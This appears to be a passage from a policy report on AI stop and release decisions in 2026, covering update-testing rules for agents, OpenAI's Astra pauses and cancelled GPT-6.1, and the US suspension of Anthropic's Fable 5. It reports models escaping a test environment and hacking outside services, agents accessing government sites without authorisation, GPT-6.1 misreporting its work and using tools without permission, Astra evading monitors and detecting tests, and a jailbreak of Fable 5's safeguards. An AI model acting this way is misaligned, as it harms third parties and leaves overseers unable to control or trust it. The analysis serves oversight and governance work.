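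The evidence from the summer incidents is also limited. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no single cause in their training. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic still suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, though it does not consider them the only cause.

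Quarantine is worthwhile even if flawed environments rarely make a model dangerous, because a model that cheats at a task doesn't learn the skill the task was meant to teach. But it should not be the only protection, because reviewers can miss flawed environments. Two other measures that also worked in the 2025 study can help with those: more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit.

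### Testing a fork before adopting it

A company can avoid some rollbacks by testing a change on a fork while the original stays in use, but it is hard to decide when the fork is good enough to replace the original. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deciding whether to let its staff use it. Anthropic later found that this test had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored internal use. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, and the test had put too little pressure on the model in long tasks. The short deadline had also encouraged testers to look for the most obvious failures.

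*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, proposes a stricter rule for agents that suggest changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. The agent may propose any change but doesn't control the test. Testers freeze the changed copy and compare it with the current version on new tasks that played no part in its design. The copy must improve on at least one chosen measure by a minimum amount. It must not do much worse than a fixed reference version on any ability the testers want to protect, and it must obey all mandatory limits, such as those on permissions. If testers use the results to improve the copy, they need new tasks to test it again.

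The rule also corrects for a biased evaluator. Suppose that an AI model grades the agent's work and prefers long answers. An update that only makes the answers longer will look like an improvement. Testers therefore have a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people, grade a separate sample of the same kind of tasks. The average difference between the two sets of grades is the evaluator's bias. The copy passes on a chosen measure if

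G − h₁ − (B + h₂) ≥ δ

Here G is the average gain according to the evaluator, B is its measured bias and δ is the smallest gain worth having. The allowances h₁ and h₂ cover the chance that the samples are unrepresentative:

h₁ = √(2 ln(1/e) / n) and h₂ = √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

The evaluator makes n comparisons, the bias check uses m, and e is the accepted probability of error in each. An agent that proposes enough bad updates may eventually get one accepted by luck, so the rule makes e smaller for each new proposal. For example, e for the tenth proposal is a hundredth of e for the first. These reductions keep the total probability of accepting a bad update below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

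The paper tested the rule in 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten updates each. Each update was equally likely to be good, raising the true score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or harmful, lowering it by 0.10. No update affected the protected ability. The smallest acceptable gain was 0.05, and in one version the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25. With 5,000 samples for each part of the test, the first update in a campaign would on average score as follows.

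| | Harmful update | Good update |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Gain according to the evaluator | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| After subtracting h₁ (about 0.04) | +0.11 | +0.46 |
| After also subtracting the bias (0.25) and h₂ (about 0.09) | −0.23 | +0.12 |

A naive rule that stops at the third row accepts both updates, because both exceed 0.05. It accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would contain no harmful update by chance (3,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 2.9), so the naive rule failed in almost every campaign that contained one. The paper's rule never accepted a harmful update.

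That safety reduced the rule's power, so it accepted only 65.7% of the good updates. Allowances are larger for later proposals, so the tenth good update would score only about 0.07 on average, and sampling error would often push its score below 0.05. With 20,000 samples for each part, the rule accepted every good update.

The contrast between the rules depends on the numbers used in the simulation. When the evaluator's bias was 0.10 or zero, the naive rule accepted no harmful updates either, because a loss of 0.10 no longer looked like a worthwhile gain. The simulation also assumes that every observation is independent and that the bias check uses the same kind of tasks as the main test. Another simulation dropped the second assumption. The true bias was still 0.25, but the check measured only 0.05, and the paper's rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. Nobody has tested the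 rule on a real agent, whose bias would be harder to measure than a simulated agent's.

Grading the samples could also take a long time. In one of the paper's examples, the first proposal needs about 85,000 observations for each measure, of which about 68,000 are for the bias check. People grading the bias-check observations at one minute each would need more than 1,100 hours. The hundredth proposal needs about 232,000 observations. A company that wants to use the rule should therefore let its agent propose only a few changes, and check them with a program that verifies answers where one exists.

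Small losses can also add up over updates. If each new version is allowed to be 0.02 worse than the last at a protected ability, ten updates could make the agent 0.20 worse without failing a test. Comparing every copy with the same reference version prevents this. When the reference becomes outdated, the paper requires its replacement to be tested separately and adds any permitted loss to a running total.

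A copy that passes still has to complete a staged release with limited work and permissions. Testers must decide beforehand what would end the release and who may end it. The agent must not change itself in the meantime, because it would no longer be the version that passed.

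## OpenAI's Astra models: a training pause and a cancelled release in 2026

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, it had a written condition for halting the development of a dangerous model but none for withdrawing a faulty one. In the summer of 2026, its Astra series became the first to meet the halting condition. Between July and November, OpenAI paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. The written condition explains only some of these decisions.

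### The "High" and "Critical" thresholds

The condition comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version was still in force that August. It covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, based on the risk of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These are the thresholds for cyberattacks.

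| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and their exploitation | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards against misuse before release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

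The Critical rule does not fully define when a halt can end. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards. Another passage adds that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the framework gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update was finished. On 18 August the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore set out its requirements for Astra in a series of public posts, after they were already needed. Even for High, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

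Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI sets scores on automated tests beforehand but treats them only as indications and weighs them with all the other evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides. That person also appoints the group's members and may act without them, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Who was doing the testing by the summer of 2026 is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the preparedness team's disbandment in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

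Under the framework's one precise threshold, AI self-improvement is Critical if a model makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anyone with the dates could check this, but only after the company had spent months in the condition it wanted to avoid. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define.

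### What the framework required

OpenAI made seven main decisions about the Astra models and the training around them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Between July and mid-August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Judgement |
| 7 August | Pause on Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Framework |
| Until 28 August | Hold on the largest planned training run | Framework for the safeguards, judgement for the hold |
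| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Judgement of whether the safeguards met the framework's test |
| Late September | Second pause in training | Judgement |
| 28 September | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement |
| November | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Judgement of whether the safeguards met the framework's test |

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the pause to harden the training environments,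 test them with attacks and extend the monitoring.

The framework did not require that pause. If safeguards seem to be failing, it obliges OpenAI to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop training. Its halt rule depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of its behavior. The public explanations blurred this distinction. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra's Critical rating. But Astra was not involved in the July incident, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed that incident.

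On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met them could continue, so the pause was narrower than the halt in the framework's Critical rule, but OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. For a model that is only forecast to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

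"Cannot rule out" is good wording for a trigger when the possible loss is very large. OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed the finding. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have run the confirming tests under the weaker controls.

OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer than the two-week pause. It first trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A small run costs less and can reveal faults, although some may appear only at full size. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead, but did not specify how much.

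### A thirty-minute limit on doubt

The most complete trigger in OpenAI's August statement applies to individual training runs and tests. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run or test.

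Under this rule, training pauses when there is doubt. At Anthropic, by contrast, reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments. A deadline also prevents an investigation from dragging on while the faulty system keeps running, as one did at Knight Capital. However, "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", and the statement has no exit condition for an individual run.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it. An agent can do serious damage in far less time, as when one deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

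OpenAI has since made part of this faster. On 18 November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs offline, and it stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Research jobs also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop is the more important improvement, because a quick switch saves little time if people spend half an hour deciding whether to use it.

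Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company under pressure to save money may be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest until August, when it found that Astra might be Critical and began requiring monitoring for all use of Astra with tools.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. The framework's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI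 had to extrapolate from a few, and it chose the more cautious classification.

Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then to subscribers and developers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, in effect quarantining the model's most dangerous skills while selling access to the rest.

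OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it concluded that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

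Zero failures are reassuring only if there were many tests. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of misbehaviour is 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 tests is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A clean result on 100 tests is therefore compatible with misbehaviour in about 3% of tasks, and Astra was about to perform many tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its report on the model's safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

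Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute gave worse results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The institute and OpenAI used different tests, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that Astra had learned to stay within boundaries more in some situations than in others.

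Monitoring was meant to catch what training had missed, but the evidence that it worked was also mixed. The system card reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. But a safeguard that managers relied on to release one model may be weaker for the next, so they need to retest it each time.

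Some people would set a lower bar for releasing a model that customers use only through OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI can withdraw it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this argument about misuse, saying that people would probably notice small abuses before large ones and the company could then pull the model. This is a good argument for staged release. But withdrawal offers less protection against a model that finds security flaws, because attackers would still know about any flaws they had already found with it. Withdrawal offers no protection during development, when the July incident happened.

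### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders cannot test such a condition, and a company can become confident because its safeguards have improved or because the delay has become expensive.

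The following Monday, 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

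These faults are probably related to the improvement, because a model that works harder to finish a task has a stronger incentive to bypass obstacles and to conceal that it did so. Beaumont reports that OpenAI saw a need to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

No threshold in the framework required the cancellation. The framework sets High and Critical levels for three abilities, and neither dishonesty nor exceeding instructions is among them. These faults matter indirectly, because a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. But OpenAI can meet that requirement in several ways, for example by showing that the model has good values or that monitors will stop it in time. To launch GPT-6.1, managers could have argued that the monitoring made up for its faults, but they decided not to.

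The decision was easier than the one over the GPT-4o update in 2025 because this time the model also did badly on tests for the faults that worried researchers. It also disrupted customers much less than a rollback would have, because none had built anything on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra remained available.

The word "scrapping" overstates what OpenAI gave up. Jackson notes that the company will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the model before the later stages of training that shape its behaviour. If those stages caused the faults, OpenAI could return to the base model and train it differently, much as Anthropic went back to a checkpoint in February. The faults may return, though, if the base model contributed to them.

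GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which is encouraging on the second of GPT-6.1's faults. The evidence on honesty is weaker, because in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions but left the underlying tendency in the model, as the change to GPT-4o's system prompt did. According to extracts from the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes the good scores harder to trust.

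Releasing GPT-6.2 may well have been right, because leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. But Jain had described the standard for GPT-6.1 without giving a numerical pass mark, so readers of the later results can't tell how close GPT-6.2 came to failing.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that stops alone may lose customers without making the world safer if a less careful rival carries on. OpenAI's framework addresses this case by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

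The last condition stops the race to the bottom, but only at the level of the least careful company. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 10, 8 and 3 on some scale, and all of them adopt this clause. The first two may drop to just above 3, but the third may not use the clause, since no company is less careful. Only the requirement that overall risk must not rise might keep the first two higher, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that requirement.

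Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar reservations. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. It dropped that unilateral promise in the third version, in February 2026. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other protections, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

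| Company | Condition for stopping | Dependence on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A Critical model without specified safeguards | May lower its safeguards to just above a less careful rival's |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No general promise to stop alone | Delay depends partly on being ahead |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Safeguards due at set capability levels | Adoption may depend on what others do |

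OpenAI's rule is the firmest of the three as written, but the 2025 revision that set it out also gave safety drills lower priority. OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous attempts to find weaknesses in its safeguards, which do not give staff the same practice at carrying out a stop.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for the other to pause that summer. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both pauses were short and partial, so they are little evidence of what either company would do if stopping meant falling a year behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters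 in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pauses and slowdowns between companies and countries. A shared trigger would mean that companies no longer had to guess whether their rivals had stopped.

### Fixed thresholds or discretion

Managers who decide case by case often face the decision when stopping is most expensive. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developers' conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but considers it negligent to let any private company make it, since the company profits from having the best model on the market. He wants governments to assess models before release. A more modest remedy is to set a threshold months earlier, when less money depends on the outcome. This also lets outsiders see whether the company kept its commitment.

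Defenders of discretion can cite the same events. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating, so that rating gave it no new reason to stop GPT-6.1. The first pause after the July incident was also a judgement call. In both cases people responded to a fault for which the framework set no threshold. If OpenAI had stopped only when a rule required it, it would have continued training in July and launched GPT-6.1 in October.

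This shows that the list of thresholds was too short. OpenAI can partly correct this by adding to the list. Suppose it barred any new model that deceives users in more than 3% of test tasks, and the current model does so in 2%. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, OpenAI would need about 3,800 tasks from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. That is practical for OpenAI, which replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol. The rule would still miss faults that are not on the list, and a model that recognises a test may pass it by behaving better than usual.

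The threshold must also measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document covering legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, relies on legal thresholds for the amount of computing used. An inspector could verify these from records far more easily than a judgement about "many hardened systems". But the amount of computing used for GPT-6.1 would not have shown an inspector that the model misreported its own work.

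OpenAI used its discretion to stop GPT-6.1, but its judgment failed in 2025, when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' unease. A sensible arrangement would therefore let managers hold back a model that passed every threshold, but not release one that had failed. OpenAI's framework allows both, since its leaders may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards.

Under the one-way rule, a badly chosen threshold will sometimes block a sound model. OpenAI would then need a way to change the threshold openly, with a written reason and new tests, instead of waiving it for that model. This is slower than an executive's decision, but for a model rated Critical, a few weeks' delay is usually minor compared with the harm the rating describes.

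### What outside auditors could check

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided when its safeguards were good enough. It disclosed much about each step, including unflattering results, but its framework provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, may change that. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start with each company's own rules.

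| What OpenAI says or requires | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls stayed paused | Records of which jobs ran, and when |
| Teams pause a run if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | The times of alerts, dismissals and pauses |
| The largest run restarted after the new requirements were in place | The dates of the security tests and of the restart |
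| Leaders decide after hearing the Safety Advisory Group | The group's written recommendations, compared with the decisions |
| Test thresholds come before the results | The dated history of each threshold |

Most of these checks need access to records more than expertise in AI. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning. An auditor could also test whether the rule works by inserting simulated security breaches into the monitoring system, without warning the teams, and counting how many lead to a pause within the time limit.

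Auditors will find it harder to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place, because no standard defines when a cyber risk is "sufficiently" small in the way that accounting standards define how to measure profits. They could report how the companies' definitions differ, and whether a model that one company calls Critical would also be Critical under another's definition. They will also need some independence from the companies that hire them, because an auditor who depends on being rehired has a reason to accept a generous interpretation of a vague rule.

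The cancellation of GPT-6.1 would be hard to audit for the same reason. An auditor could rerun the tests and confirm the scores, but would need a threshold that OpenAI had written down before it saw the results to judge whether GPT-6.1 had failed or GPT-6.2 had passed.

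## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a few weeks before OpenAI began voluntarily pausing its Astra models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

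### Three days in use, eighteen days under controls

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations |
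| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials say they then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

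The Commerce Department's letter specified the restrictions but set no condition for lifting them. They would last until the department sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The government had not published a threshold for suspending a model either, so Anthropic had no written rule from which to predict the order or work out how to end it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected.

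### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own staff. A company can often estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the address would not show that an engineer working in Texas is Canadian.

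Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests come from customers' software through the API, with no person logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a foreign employee may use a restricted model indirectly through an internal tool. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors as well as its own users. Breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic cut off everyone.

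A restriction can be narrow only if the system's operators can already tell the restricted group from everyone else. The partial return on 26 June met that condition because Anthropic could check a list of organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because its users were few and known. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

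The department could have started with such a list. Defenders would then have kept Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign researchers could have continued using the models they were trying to repair. Rozenshtein had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that restricting those researchers might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the day after the order that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a serious jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks called the order reluctant and hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as possible (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump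 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials told Axios that they singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached Mythos's level.

Officials also worried about Chinese access to the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raises the possibility of distillation, in which people train a new model on an existing model's answers. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

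Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing models for such findings would halt almost all releases by leading developers, since no company could prevent every jailbreak. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 security leaders also wanted the order reversed. They argued that it took a tool away from defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, took its place.

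In the rule for deciding when to stop a system, L is the loss that stopping would prevent, and the two sides disagreed mainly about how large it was. If attackers could get the same help from other public models, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little loss, even if the jailbreak certainly worked. But even a small probability of misuse could justify a suspension if the jailbreak gave attackers abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

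Anthropic's later tests support its view of the reported findings. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had found, and a determined attacker using the same method might have found something worse. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result.

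Given that uncertainty, officials had a reasonable case for a short pause while independent testers tried the method on harder targets and ran the same tasks on other models. They had a weaker case for suspending the models worldwide for weeks. Anthropic had already made a first comparison with other models by the evening of the order, so an independent check need not have taken long.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made the motives for the order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. A threshold published before the release would have protected Anthropic from arbitrary treatment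 and helped the government answer the accusation that the two were linked.

### The legal basis and Congress's questions

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

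The letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence for a product when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain it. Yet the order covered foreigners from every country, including US allies.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

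To get around this difficulty, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer about a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The essay also doubts that the possibility of distillation is enough to make access equivalent to handing over the model. Its reason is that export rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude a program's machine-readable code, even though experts can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

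On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent the commerce secretary twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), asked what evidence supported the order and whether other models had the same ability, including models whose weights anyone can download. It also asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide, both of which a complete trigger would have specified.

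Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that such letters do not need the multi-department review that licence applications get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules for powerful models and pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler noted that companies now knew the government had tools to use against those that ignored it. The R Street Institute argues that the Fable order amounted to the mandatory approval that the June executive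 order had disclaimed.

No court decided whether the government had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned. The government can still argue that it has this power, and another company could face the same uncertainty.

### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

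The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. Even if the block stops 99% of attempts using that technique, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a small error rate can affect many users. In a hypothetical case, one coding request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic had already accepted many such errors when it launched Fable 5, because a wide safety margin makes small jailbreaks less useful.

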